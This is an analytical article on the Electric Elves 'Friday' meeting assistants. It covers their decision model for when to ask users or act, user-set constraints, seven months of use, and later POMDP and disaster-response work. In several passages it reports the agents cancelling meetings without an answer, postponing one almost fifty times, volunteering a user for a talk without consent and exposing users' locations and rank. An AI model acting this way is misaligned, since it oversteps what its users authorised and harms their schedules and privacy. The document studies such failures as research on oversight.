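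The model also assumes that every reply is correct, so a user who asks for a 15-minute delay is expected to arrive on time for the new start. People running late often underestimate how long they will take, so the model probably overvalues asking. In the earlier example of the 2:55 decision, the user's answer was worth 1.2 points. If a user who promises to arrive at 3:15 has a 30% chance of keeping the others waiting another 15 minutes, the answer is worth only about 0.7.

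The general form of the model could have handled a user whose answer was too optimistic. In the example of the three times, the user had asked to move the meeting to 3:15, but the agent expected them at 3:30. The researchers had therefore considered this problem, but they left it out of the value the delay MDP gives to a reply.

Finally, each Friday makes its decision without considering any others. If two people are late for the same meeting, both their agents may interrupt them, although a delay requested by one might be enough for both. Scerri and colleagues suggest that an agent could hold back its question if another agent was likely to postpone the meeting. They also note that a user who receives many requests at once will answer each more slowly. The delay MDP includes neither effect, so it may overestimate the chance of a prompt reply on days when several of a user's meetings need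 a decision.

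## Limits that users set on their agents

Some members of the group told their Fridays never to move a meeting to lunchtime. Others required theirs to ask before acting in certain situations. Users entered these rules, which Scerri and colleagues call constraints, through a form that listed features such as the time of the meeting and the user's location. One example constraint allows Friday only to ask its user if the meeting is five minutes away and Friday has already told the other participants whether the user will come.

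Friday's policy was optimal only for the estimates its designers had put in the Markov decision process (MDP), and those estimates left out some of what users knew about themselves. In an example from Scerri and colleagues, a user knows that they will always make the decision themselves if they are in their office when a meeting is due to start.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 8. Asking the user loses 1 point for the interruption. If five minutes pass without a reply, Friday makes the decision and 1 more point is lost. With the designers' average reply time of five minutes, the chance of a reply within that time is 63%, so asking is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 7 − 1, or about 7.9, and Friday should act without asking. But if a user always answers at once, asking is worth 9, so the policy that is optimal for the average reply time is wrong for that user.

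The lunchtime rule fills a different gap, since Scerri and colleagues do not list the time of day among the factors that affect the penalty for moving a meeting. If the time of day had no effect, the penalty for moving a meeting from 11:45 to noon was no larger than the penalty for moving it from 9:45 to 10:00.

Cesta, Collia and D'Aloisi (1998) had already given users tools to constrain and monitor the agents that arranged their meetings. According to Scerri and colleagues, those agents did not reason about when to hand a decision back to the user. Friday had to combine its users' rules with a policy that determined when to hand decisions back.

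### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint can forbid or require either a state or an action in a state. Each kind sets the probability of an event under Friday's policy to zero or one. The examples of requirements in the table are invented.

| Constraint | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability that Friday ever reaches the state is 0 | The meeting starts at noon |
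| Forbidden action | The probability that Friday ever reaches the state and takes the action there is 0 | Friday acts without asking while the user is in the office at the start of the meeting |
| Required state | The probability that Friday eventually reaches the state is 1 | The other participants know whether the user is coming |
| Required action | The probability that Friday eventually reaches the state and takes the action there is 1 | Friday asks the user five minutes before the meeting |

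Users who wanted Friday to ask them in a particular situation forbade every other action instead of requiring it to ask. The ban applied only if the situation arose. A required action is a much stronger demand, because Friday must also make sure that the situation arises. For example, if a user required Friday to ask them a question while they were in the office, Friday could not guarantee this on a day when they might be somewhere else.

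The lunchtime rule that Scerri and colleagues describe applies only to a starting time of exactly 12:00, so Friday could still move the meeting to 12:15. To protect the whole lunch hour, a user would have to specify a range of times, which the form allowed.

### How a prohibition spreads backwards

A rule about one state can restrict what Friday does much earlier. Suppose, in a simplified example, that a meeting is due to start at 11:45 and the user is still out of the building at 11:40. Friday can either ask the user or announce that they will not attend. If it asks, there is an 80% chance of a reply by 11:45. If none comes, Friday can only postpone the meeting to noon or cancel it, but the user has forbidden meetings at noon and has also forbidden Friday to cancel anything.

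| Time | Action | Possible result | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:45, no reply | Postpone by 15 minutes | A meeting at noon | No |
| 11:45, no reply | Cancel | No meeting | No |
| 11:40 | Ask the user | A reply (80%), or 11:45 with no reply (20%) | No |
| 11:40 | Announce that the user will not attend | The others start without the user | Yes |

Friday has no permitted action in the 11:45 state, so it can obey both rules only by avoiding that state. Asking at 11:40 might lead to it, so asking becomes forbidden. If the user had also forbidden Friday to announce an absence, Friday would have no permitted action at 11:40 either, and the prohibition would extend back another step.

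Together, the user's two rules stop Friday from asking a question, although neither rule mentions questions. The user would probably have preferred to be asked. The real Friday usually had more actions to choose from, and so more ways to avoid this problem, but users could still have found it hard to predict what a combination of rules would do.

Friday accepts no risk of reaching a forbidden state if it has an alternative, so the result would be the same if the chance of getting no reply were 1% instead of 20%. A large penalty would still allow small risks. If a noon meeting carried a penalty of 1,000 points, an action with a 0.1% chance of causing one would lose 1 point on average, and Friday would accept that risk for a gain of 2.

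### How the algorithm changed

Standard value iteration calculates one number for each state, its expected reward. The group's version calculates three things:

- F, which is true if Friday might break a prohibition from this state onwards
- N, the set of requirements that Friday is certain to meet from this state onwards
- U, the expected reward

The algorithm starts with the rules that apply directly to each state and then repeatedly updates all the states, as in ordinary value iteration. For each action, F is true if the state or the action is forbidden, or if F is true for at least one possible next state. N contains the requirements that Friday meets immediately and those it is certain to meet from every possible next state. The algorithm calculates U in the usual way.

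To choose between two actions, the algorithm compares F before anything else and prefers the action that cannot break a prohibition. If they are equal on F, it prefers the one that meets more requirements. It compares expected rewards only if the actions are still equal. (The published formula lets one action win on requirements only if it meets all those that the other meets and at least one more. It does not settle the choice between two actions that each meet a different requirement.)

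Because rewards come last, the algorithm can compute F and N for every state before it calculates any rewards. It then runs ordinary value iteration on the remaining states and actions. The extra work grows only in proportion to the number of constraints.

### When the guarantee holds

Scerri and colleagues prove that the method is correct. The probability that Friday will break a prohibition is zero if F is false for the state in which it starts, and above zero if F is true. The proof sorts states by the smallest number of steps in which Friday could break a prohibition. The algorithm marks the states that break one directly, then those one step away, then those two steps away, until none are left to mark.

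The researchers sketch a similar proof for requirements, with one exception. If Friday has to get an answer from its user and can keep asking, with an even chance of an answer each time, it will eventually succeed with probability 1, but no fixed number of questions guarantees an answer. They decided to count such a requirement as unmet.

These proofs apply to the model, and the algorithm considers only next states whose probability in the model is above zero. The exact probabilities do not affect F, so the designers could be badly wrong about how quickly a user replies without weakening a prohibition. But if something happens that has zero probability in the model, Friday may end up in a forbidden state.

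At ISI, a user's limit could be violated whenever a meeting had more than one participant whose agent could postpone it. In the model, only the user's own Friday can change the starting time. If Pynadath had forbidden noon meetings and Tambe had not, Tambe's Friday could still have moved their joint meeting to noon. A sensor error could cause a similar failure, for instance by making Friday fail to apply a rule about being in the office.

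Users could also set rules that contradicted each other. If a prohibition conflicted with a requirement, Friday obeyed the prohibition, although the designers could have reversed this priority. Friday could use the calculated values to identify the states where rules conflicted and warn its user.

Prohibitions are harder to apply when every action open to Friday might break one. F is then true for every action, and the algorithm treats a small chance of breaking one rule the same as the certainty of breaking several. Taken literally, this applies to any meeting originally scheduled for noon. Such a meeting starts in a state that the lunchtime rule forbids, so the user's other prohibitions don't affect Friday's choice until the meeting moves. A user could avoid this by limiting the lunchtime rule to meetings first scheduled for another time.

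### The argument from Asimov's first law

The group presented its constraints as an answer to a challenge from Weld and Etzioni (1994). In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, they argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. In one of their examples, someone tells a program to free up disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from a 1942 story, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction.

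Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids the agent from making a particular condition false, even if it can't carry out a person's order otherwise. A "restore" rule requires the agent to put things back when it has finished, unless doing so would conflict with an order. They preferred these rules to a numerical measure of harm because an agent looking for the best plan might have to examine every possible plan, while an agent following the rules could stop at the first plan it found that achieved the goal and obeyed them.

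Their method assumed that the agent had complete information, that each action had a predictable result, and that nothing but the agent changed the world. They left open how to relax these assumptions, none of which was true of Friday.

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) take up the challenge with the Electric Elves in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*. They argue that research on adjustable autonomy had concentrated on one agent and one person, relying on assumptions that fail in a team, and had given people no guarantees of safety beyond whatever the agent's designers considered optimal. To address this, they added the four kinds of constraint to an MDP, which can handle unpredictable results. *Asimovian Multiagents*, which Tambe co-wrote with Schurr, Varakantham and others, later applied Asimov's laws to teams of people and agents.

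The case for guarantees is strong where the designers' estimates might be wrong, because a prohibition applies no matter how many points they assigned to a mistake. However, the MDP relaxes only some of Weld and Etzioni's assumptions. It includes the user's unpredictable movements and replies, but not what the other agents might do to the meeting.

The older definition also deals better with the meeting originally scheduled for noon. An agent breaks a "dont-disturb" rule only by causing a new violation. If a file is already readable by everybody when the agent starts work, a rule against making files readable does not require the agent to protect it. An agent can therefore obey any set of these rules by changing nothing, so any set of them is consistent. Friday's prohibitions had no such safe default because time passed whether or not Friday acted, as the example of the 11:45 meeting shows.

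Asimov's law protects everybody, whereas each user at ISI wrote rules for their own Friday, and those rules took priority over the expected reward for the whole team. A user whose rules never let Friday do anything but ask would have brought back the endless waiting of the earliest version.

### Ten constraints together

To measure how much the constraints restricted Friday, Scerri and colleagues combined the rules of all the Electric Elves users, which gave ten distinct constraints. They added these one at a time to the MDP for late arrivals and averaged the results over five different orders. They also built three larger versions of the MDP, with up to 4,400 states, by having Friday make decisions more often.

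| | No constraints | All ten constraints |
|---|---|---|
| States still in use | 2,760 | 1,580 |
| Average actions available in each | 3.289 | 2.476 |
| State–action pairs to consider (approximate) | 9,100 | 3,900 |

The ten constraints removed 1,180 states, or 43% of the total. They also reduced the time to compute a policy by 28%, even counting the time spent working out the constraints' effects. For the largest MDP, the reduction was 53%.

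Scerri and colleagues also report that the constraints cut the size of the strategy space by 50%, measured by the logarithm of the number of possible strategies. Halving the logarithm reduces the number of strategies to its square root, which removes far more than half of them. A million strategies would become a thousand, and an MDP with 10 to the power of 1,400 strategies would be left with 10 to the power of 700.

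That is still far too many for the constraints to determine what Friday should do, so it needed the MDP to choose among the remaining strategies. No single user was able or willing to provide ten constraints, so each user's Friday had even more strategies left than in the combined test and probably saved less time. The experiment measured the number of strategies and the computing time, but not how much the constraints reduced expected reward or whether users were happier with the results.

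## What seven months of use showed

The rebuilt Friday was in daily use, so the group could judge it by what happened to real meetings as well as by experiments on its policy. Two articles from 2002 describe its use in the second half of 2000. Both report that Friday often rescheduled meetings without its user's help, but their counts of the meetings it monitored differ by more than 400.

### Two counts of the meetings

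Chalupsky and colleagues give exact totals for the whole group, while Scerri and colleagues give a rounded total and describe what was typical for one user.

| | Chalupsky and colleagues | Scerri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9 | 10 |
| Meetings the agents monitored | 1,128 | Nearly 700 |
| Meetings that moved | 285 (25%) | About half, for most users |
| Share of these that Friday moved by itself | 230 (81%) | Usually half or more |
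| Treatment of cancelled meetings | Not stated | Counted as delayed |
| Treatment of repeated delays | Not stated | Counted once per meeting |

A longer period of use probably doesn't explain the higher total of 1,128. Scerri and colleagues' figure averages about 100 meetings a month from June to December. At that rate the agents would have needed until about May 2001 to reach the higher total, and many users left after December.

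The two articles may have counted meetings differently. If three users attended the same meeting, three Fridays monitored it, which could count as one meeting or three. The two totals would be consistent if one article counted each meeting once, the other counted it once per Friday, and the average meeting included 1.6 people with agents. Neither article confirms this.

The rates of delay are easier to reconcile, because a typical user's rate can differ a lot from the rate for the group. Scerri and colleagues report that some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. Suppose two users had 250 meetings each and moved 20% of them, while eight users had 25 each and moved half. Most users would have had half their meetings moved, but only 29% of all 700 meetings would have been moved. Scerri and colleagues also counted regular meetings that the group cancelled, for instance because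 of travel, and Chalupsky and colleagues may have left these out.

These differences mean that the figures can't be combined. The 81% applies only to the 285 meetings in Chalupsky and colleagues' count.

Both articles conclude from the figures that Friday's independent decisions and its users' interventions were useful. However, the figures measure how active Friday was, and the 230 would include any meeting it postponed for no good reason. The 55 meetings moved by hand were not necessarily corrections of Friday's mistakes, since users could ask for a delay themselves. If half of a typical user's meetings really did move, people may often have been late or travelling, or Friday may have been too ready to postpone.

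The volume of messages between agents is even weaker evidence. Both articles chart the daily totals and present the large numbers as a sign of how much coordination the group needed. The totals fell at weekends, during holidays and around final exams. But part of the traffic was housekeeping, which declined as the system became more stable. The meeting that one Friday agent delayed almost fifty times must also have generated far more messages than a meeting that moved once.

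Scerri and colleagues charted the number of steps Friday took for each meeting. The number varied, and Friday often transferred control several times, for example when its user did not respond. The rebuilt agent was therefore changing its strategy to suit the situation, as its designers had intended, although the chart can't show whether it chose well.

### No repeat of the old errors

After the MDP replaced the decision trees, the agents never repeated their four serious errors: the two wrong cancellations, the almost fifty delays and the unwanted offer of a talk. Scerri and colleagues call this the "most emphatic evidence" of success. The agents still made mistakes, but they typically just asked the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

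Neither article dates the change, but the rebuilt Friday may have been handling meetings by 20 July. The auction logs include an MDP's decision on that day, and the group chose an MDP for the speaker auctions because one had already worked for late arrivals. If it was handling meetings by then, the first version was used for at most seven weeks after the agents started on 1 June, and the new one for at least five months before the end of the year.

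Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. If each of the four errors had been equally likely to happen on any day from 1 June to 31 December, the chance of all four falling in the first seven weeks would be 0.23⁴, or about 0.3%. The calculation is rough, partly because the researchers picked the four errors as examples of the first version's failures. A serious mistake of a new kind would not count as a repeat, but Scerri and colleagues say that the agents "never made catastrophically bad decisions", which presumably covers new mistakes too.

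Other changes besides the MDP could have made the difference. The group kept fixing bugs and improving the software, users learned how their agents behaved, and some users set rules that required Friday to ask before acting. The researchers never ran the two versions side by side, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Three simple rules, added to the first version, would also have prevented all four errors:

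- Never cancel a meeting without an answer from the user.
- Never postpone the same meeting more than three times.
- Never offer the user as a speaker without their agreement.

The rebuilt Friday already had the limit of three delays, which alone ruled out a repeat of the fifty.

The MDP should do better than these rules in other ways. Suppose a user is ill at home and doesn't answer, and the meeting is pointless without them. The rules would stop Friday from cancelling, so it might postpone the meeting three times before telling the others that its user was not coming. An agent that weighs the probabilities and penalties could cancel at once. The group would have needed to compare how long people waited and how often the agents interrupted them to show this advantage, because the absence of the four old errors does not show it.

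This evidence also can't show that the errors are very rare. If something has not happened in n independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Even if the rebuilt Friday handled all of the nearly 700 meetings, it could still wrongly cancel about one meeting in 230. At that rate, a user with 250 meetings in seven months would expect about one wrong cancellation.

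#### Who judged the mistakes

Scerri and colleagues describe the agents' decisions as reasonable but not always optimal, and note that users' feedback was too subjective to determine which decisions were best. Their statement about the remaining mistakes depends on what people noticed. Users can recognise an unnecessary question more easily than an unnecessary delay, because they have to answer the question but can't see what would have happened without the delay.

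The group could have checked part of this from Friday's logs. Friday tracked its user's location, so the logs might have shown how often users arrived in time for the new start after a meeting was moved by 15 minutes. If users were often still late, Friday was disrupting everyone's schedule for little benefit. Neither article reports how often they arrived in time.

The people who judged the agents had also built them, and may have forgiven delays that would have annoyed ordinary office workers. But they were looking for failures and published the ones they found in the first version, so they would probably have noticed another cancelled meeting with the division director.

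#### Why daily use still counts

Despite these gaps, the months of use revealed problems that a laboratory test could not have. The early tests on 58 meetings showed neither the endless waiting nor any of the four serious errors. These problems appeared only when the agents worked for people who drove to work, left their desks and forgot to answer messages.

The rebuilt Friday ran under the same conditions for much longer. It made many thousands of decisions about when to ask and when to act, using unreliable information about where people were, and those decisions had real consequences for its users. An experiment with volunteers and invented meetings would have been easier to measure but would not have had those consequences.

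Scerri and colleagues add that several people began using the agents daily only after the MDP had replaced the trees. If so, the first version made its four errors while fewer people depended on it, which makes the later record more impressive. That people kept using the agents also suggests they found them tolerable, although members of a research group might hesitate to switch off their leader's project.

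The seven months of use are good evidence that the rebuilt system was safe enough for a cooperative group to keep using, but much weaker evidence that it needed an MDP to be that safe.

### What users gained

Chalupsky and colleagues report that group members rarely emailed each other about being late, because the agents dealt with delays, and that people spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. The weekly emails to find a speaker almost disappeared too. According to Scerri and colleagues, people commonly used the page of users' locations to find somebody they would otherwise have had to track down. Users with a mobile device could learn of schedule changes, postpone meetings or order meals while away from the office.

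USC Viterbi describes how Tambe, who had gone to the airport to collect a visitor, got stuck in traffic on the way to a meeting. His agent determined from the GPS reading that he would be late and acted without his help. An assistant that waits for instructions is least useful in cases like this, because a driver in traffic can't safely write to five colleagues.

If a visitor was due on the day of a meeting, the agents also followed the flight, told the group when it landed, and moved the meeting if the flight was late. Chalupsky and colleagues point out that most people would think it unreasonable to have a secretary check a flight every few minutes. If the visitor was arriving the day before the meeting, the agents faxed a welcome to the hotel with a list of good restaurants nearby.

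Neither article measures these benefits. The researchers did not count emails or measure waiting times before and after introducing the agents, and any drop in email might be partly because the same messages now reached people through dialog boxes and handhelds.

If the 230 automatic changes took place over seven months, the agents made about one a day for the whole group, or fewer than four a month for each of the nine users. If each change spared three people a five-minute wait, the group would have saved about 58 hours in total, or a little over six hours per user. The net saving would be smaller because people also lost time to Friday's questions and to unwanted delays, but neither article reports how much. The saving was probably small compared with the work of building the system, but the researchers were testing a technology and did not need it to save more time than it took to build.

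### Privacy and changed habits

The constant monitoring that made these services possible also made users feel that they had less privacy. Scerri and colleagues mention both the web page that continually posted users' locations and the monitoring by users' own agents.

Friday's users gave up some control over what they revealed, because colleagues could look up their location without their knowledge. By contrast, someone who phones to say they are running late can blame the traffic or not mention where they are. Students and professors could look each other up equally easily, but students usually have more reason to worry about who notices that they left early.

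The location page was also less necessary than the location data. Friday needed its user's location to predict whether they would be late, but the other participants only needed to know whether and when the user would arrive. The group could have kept the rescheduling without publishing anyone's location, but it would have lost a service that people found useful.

The agents used credit card numbers to order lunch, which raised a separate security problem. Scerri and colleagues list this as an issue but do not describe any theft or misuse.

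Some users also changed their habits to suit the agents, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. They probably had some reason to expect an unnecessary delay, which seems to conflict with the claim that Friday's remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked too early.

Greater punctuality saves some working time but also uses some up. If six people each arrive two minutes early for a meeting, they use up 12 minutes in total. If one of them is five minutes late, the other five lose 25 minutes. If nobody can use the early minutes, having everyone arrive early is worthwhile only if at least 48% of meetings would otherwise have started five minutes late.

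The MDP could not have predicted this change of habit because it assumes that users move around the building with fixed probabilities that do not depend on Friday's policy. Real users learned how Friday responded when people were late, and they adjusted. This would also have made the agents' record look better, because people who arrive early give Friday fewer difficult decisions.

### What the group concluded eight years later

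In 2002, privacy and changed habits took up one paragraph of a long article about adjustable autonomy. By 2008, they were a main subject of a retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, subtitled *What Went Wrong and Why*. They still call the agents "successfully deployed", but they describe the project's failures and the research that followed from them.

The project began as a study of how software agents coordinate as a team. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues say that coordination remained an interesting challenge, but that adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms raised problems they had not anticipated. For adjustable autonomy, this can be true only of the original plan. Before running the agents around the clock, the group had tested a way for them to learn when to ask, so it had foreseen the problem but underestimated it. Privacy and social norms do seem to have surprised the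 group, since neither was part of the first design or the MDP's rewards.

The agents apparently broke the social norm that colleagues don't openly rank each other by importance. According to a summary of the case in a public database of AI incidents, the agents revealed a hierarchy of employees' value that they used to resolve conflicts between meetings.

The summary does not explain how people noticed this hierarchy, but the MDP's reward formula suggests one way. The formula includes a value for the user's individual contribution to a meeting. Suppose that postponing a meeting loses 3 points but ensures that a late participant can attend, and that a professor's presence is worth 8 points and a student's is worth 2. Friday should then postpone the meeting for a late professor, for a net gain of 5 points, but let the others start without a late student. Anyone who attends both meetings can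 work out whose presence has the higher value without seeing the numbers.

People make the same judgement when deciding whether to wait for somebody, but they can do so tactfully. They may wait a few minutes for the student out of politeness, or say the room is booked until four. Friday applied its values consistently, which made them easier to detect.

Hiding the ranking would have made Friday's decisions worse by its own measure. If Friday had valued both people at 5 points, it would have postponed both meetings. The group would have lost 3 points and gained the student's 2, a net loss of 1 point. Some offices might gladly accept that loss. But the MDP could not account for this tradeoff, because its rewards covered delays, lateness, attendance and interruptions, but not what people might infer from a decision.

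Other norms are easier to express in the model. For example, it is rude to keep changing the time of a meeting, so the group added a penalty that rises with each delay. Norms about what to reveal are harder to express because they depend on what people infer from an action, and different people can infer different things from the same action.

### An entry in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, lists the Electric Elves case as *Incident 44*, "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms". According to the entry, researchers found that the assistants violated their users' privacy and could not follow the norms of the office.

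The AI Incident Database entry is based only on the 2008 retrospective, so it adds no independent evidence. The entry dates the incident to 1 July 2008, but one of the database's classification schemes gives June 2000. The year 2000 is correct. The 2008 date is close to the retrospective's publication in June 2008.

A fuller description in *Incident 44* lists two violations, publishing users' locations and exposing the hierarchy. The title fits the hierarchy well but the locations less well, because the group had deliberately set up a page to show where people were. The agents did what their designers wanted, but the designers had not thought enough about how it would feel to be on the page.

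The same objection applies to how the database classifies the incident's cause. Its "Specification" category covers systems whose behaviour did not match their designers' or operators' true intentions, and an automatic classification lists the AI as the cause and the outcome as unintentional. Publishing locations was intentional, even if the discomfort was not. "Specification" would suit the almost fifty delays much better, because that Friday agent correctly applied a rule that failed to capture what anyone wanted.

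But the description doesn't mention those delays, the cancelled meetings or the unwanted talk. These are the best-documented failures in the case, and people would probably see some of them as breaches of social norms too. A human assistant who moved one meeting fifty times, or promised a colleague's time without permission, would soon be criticized. Someone who knew the case only from the database would think of it as a privacy problem and miss the question of when an agent should act alone.

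The entry also lists the harm as psychological and the case as a near miss. Scerri and colleagues report that users felt they had less privacy, though most were comfortable with their agents. "Psychological harm" is a strong term for this, and "near miss" is too weak because the loss of privacy did happen.

The database lists the system's autonomy as "medium", which it defines as a system making a decision while a human oversees the resulting action. That definition fits a meeting that Friday moved after its user had replied, but not the 230 meetings that the agents rescheduled automatically or the research meeting that Pynadath's Friday cancelled when he did not answer. The database gives each system only one rating, so it has no suitable category for an agent whose autonomy changes from one decision to the next.

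## The travel assistant at DARPA and later tests of the design

DARPA, which had funded the Electric Elves, liked the results enough to ask the researchers for a version it could use. The office agents were a poor fit because they needed detailed information about people's calendars, which raised problems of privacy and of access to the agency's internal services. So the researchers deployed a different application, the Travel Elves, which ran entirely outside the agency and could reach travellers through wireless devices such as mobile phones.

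Knoblock and colleagues wrote that "things did not go exactly as planned" at DARPA, and the experience led them to new research. But these problems are weak evidence about Friday's way of sharing decisions, because the travel agents made hardly any decisions for their users.

### What the travel agents did

Knoblock's *Building Software Agents for Planning, Monitoring, and Optimizing Travel* (2004) describes six agents for monitoring a trip. The traveller entered an itinerary and chose which parts to monitor.

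| Agent | What it monitored | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Airfare | The price of the itinerary | Reported a drop |
| Schedule change | The published timetable | Reported a change |
| Flight status | Delays and cancellations | Reported them, and faxed the hotel if the arrival slipped past 5 p.m. |
| Earlier flight | Flights leaving before the booked one | Listed them |
| Flight connection | Connecting flights and their gates | Reported their status |
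| Restaurant | The traveller's GPS position | Listed the nearest restaurants |

The fax to the hotel was the only action the agent took on the traveller's behalf. In one example from actual use, Pynadath's flight to Washington was due to arrive at 7:59 p.m. instead of 7:29, and the agent faxed the hotel a request to hold his room.

The agent did not need to ask Pynadath before sending the fax, because a fixed rule is good enough when one mistake does so much less harm than the other. If an unnecessary fax loses 0.1 points, a lost room loses 50, and the fax always saves the room, the agent should send it whenever the chance of losing the room without it is above 0.2%.

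The rule Knoblock describes may still have had a gap. Pynadath's flight was due well after 5 p.m. even without the delay, so his room was already at some risk. Read literally, the rule would not have triggered a fax for an evening flight that was on time.

The planning side of the system also left the choices to the traveller, who could overrule any recommendation. *Getting from here to there* describes the system's two main tools: Heracles helped to plan a trip, and Theseus ran the monitoring agents. In an example of Knoblock's, Heracles compares four days of airport parking at $16 a day with a $23 taxi fare and recommends the taxi. The fare appears to cover one journey, but two would still cost less than parking.

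### Depending on other people's websites

The travel agents got their information from airline, hotel and weather websites, which the researchers did not control. To read a site, an agent used a wrapper, a program that uses the layout of the pages to turn them into structured data. If an airline redesigned its page, the wrapper could stop working or pick up the wrong item.

If a wrapper extracts the scheduled arrival time instead of the expected one, the agent will report that a late flight is on time. This error differs from Friday's in that a better rule for when to ask the traveller would not prevent it, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

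Knoblock's group built wrappers with a learning program called Stalker, which needed a person to label examples. To reduce the labelling, Stalker learned two rules for finding the same item, one working from the top of the page and the other from the bottom. When the rules disagreed, at least one was wrong, so Stalker had the person label that page. The early version of Friday had no comparable check on its decision trees. A second tree that split examples by meeting size instead of time of day might have exposed some of their over-generalisations.

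The group also built a program to notice when a website had changed. It learned what the extracted data normally looked like and compared new data with those patterns. In a large test it identified 95% of the sites that had changed, and the system could then relearn the wrapper automatically. The 95% figure does not measure how often the relearned wrappers were correct.

Websites could also be unpredictably slow, and a report of a new gate is useless once the flight has left. Theseus therefore ran requests in parallel and passed on each piece of data as soon as it arrived. A later addition used earlier requests to predict the result of a new one, and started on the next step before the real result came.

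These known weak points of the technology show that a travel assistant can fail badly without having to decide whether to ask the user or act on its own. They don't establish what went wrong at DARPA.

### Different users and different mistakes

USC Viterbi called the office users "guinea pigs" for their own system. If an agent reported an impossible arrival time, a researcher at ISI could guess that a wrapper had broken and ask a colleague to fix it. A traveller from DARPA was probably less able to diagnose the fault and had less reason to forgive it.

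Constant monitoring also gives rare errors many chances to occur. Suppose an agent checks a flight every five minutes for six hours, and 1% of its readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 52% chance of at least one wrong reading. Sending an alert only after two matching readings would remove most of these errors, but not those from a broken wrapper, which would probably return the same wrong reading twice.

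Mistakes also harmed different people. When Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting, it disrupted a whole group, but they were in one building and could reschedule. A false report that a flight was late would mostly harm one traveller, who might miss the flight and be unable to get another that day.

The move to travel avoided the privacy problems of the office calendars but left the office design untested on outsiders. Members of the group later tested parts of that design separately, mostly in models and simulations.

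### An assistant that can't be sure where its user is

Friday's delay MDP assumed that the user's reported location was correct. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does not require that assumption. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation, including silence.

Suppose the sensors place a user in the office, but such readings are right only 90% of the time. The user takes an average of five minutes to reply when in the office and an hour when elsewhere. The table shows how the agent's belief changes after it sends a question.

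| Minutes without a reply | Probability that the user is in the office | Chance of a reply in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 58% |
| 5 | 78% | 51% |
| 10 | 59% | 41% |
| 15 | 37% | 28% |
| 20 | 19% | 18% |

The delay MDP would put the chance of a reply at 63% in every row, because it assigns no probability to the user being out of the office. If the user's decision is worth 8 points more than the agent's and each further five minutes of waiting loses 3 points, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a reply is above 37.5%. The POMDP agent should therefore give up after 15 minutes, while the MDP agent should keep waiting unless the points lost per five minutes increase.

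A POMDP policy is harder to compute than an MDP policy because it needs an action for every possible belief, not just every state, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Even if an agent rounded each probability to the nearest 10%, it would have 11 possible beliefs about two locations, 66 about three and 92,378 about ten.

*Exploiting Belief Bounds* (Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe, 2005) addresses this problem for personal assistants, whose uses include rescheduling meetings. Standard methods are slow partly because they plan for every belief at every moment, including beliefs the agent could never have. For example, if the agent is certain at 2:50 that a user is 20 miles away, it can't sensibly believe at 2:55 that the user is in the meeting room. The paper's three techniques use this kind of steady progress to restrict the calculation.

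Varakantham and colleagues added their techniques to two of the fastest existing algorithms for finding exact policies and made them about ten times faster. But the work grows so steeply with each added location that this speedup allows for few more locations. In the rounding example, a fourth location raises the number of beliefs from 66 to 286 and a fifth raises it to 1,001, so an agent that could handle ten times as many beliefs could add one location but not two.

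In some applications, a policy slightly worse than the best one is acceptable if there is a known limit on how much worse it can be. Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Computation of Error Bounded Solutions in POMDPs*, developed two further techniques that speed up the calculation while limiting this loss. For an office assistant, a policy guaranteed to lose no more than half a point per meeting would probably be acceptable, since the penalties are rough estimates.

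A POMDP also needs more estimates than an MDP. An MDP treats sensor readings as certain, while the designers of a POMDP have to measure or guess how often each sensor is wrong. If the location readings in the earlier example were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the agent should wait 25 minutes before giving up, not 15.

The reported result is about computing time. It makes this kind of assistant more practical but does not show that users would have had fewer wrong cancellations or shorter waits.

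### Many aircraft and few people

At ISI, each Friday assistant had its own user to ask, but *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied transfer-of-control strategies to many unmanned aircraft and a few people.

In such a team, the operators have limited time to answer questions. If 60 aircraft each send one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes, answering them occupies two operators full time. If the rate doubles, the two operators can answer only half the questions, even if they are willing to answer them all.

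The researchers kept the planned sequences of transfers, so a slow reply could not hold up the team indefinitely, but they had a mobile agent, a program that moves between team members, carry them out. The agent took a decision round the group and either obtained a person's input or decided by itself. The researchers also represented each coordination task as a separate role, so the program could work out which tasks might benefit from a person's judgement.

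This arrangement could help with a problem in the office design, where two late participants' Fridays might both interrupt their users about the same meeting. If a single program handles the decision, it can ask one person and stop once it has an answer. The researchers describe their results with the aircraft as initial.

### When the person may be wrong

The delay MDP also assumed that a user's reply was correct. Tambe and others had reason to doubt this after working on DEFACTO, a disaster simulation in which a human commander and a team of agents send fire engines to burning buildings. Following the commander's advice sometimes made the team perform worse. The commander could see the whole city but not what each fire engine faced.

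Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, therefore added a step in which the agents and the person try to settle a disagreement. In their model, either side can make the decision or transfer control of it to the other. A decision is consistent if the other side has no objection, and inconsistent otherwise. The team can carry out an inconsistent decision anyway or spend time trying to resolve the conflict. The team gets a reward only if it finishes before the deadline.

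Schurr and colleagues write that earlier planning for adjustable autonomy assumed human decisions to be infallible. That is a fair description of the delay MDP, but not of the utility model of Scerri and colleagues, in which the quality of a user's decision includes the chance of a mistake. The utility model could lower the value of asking a user who was often wrong, but once the user had replied, the decision was final, even if that particular answer was doubtful.

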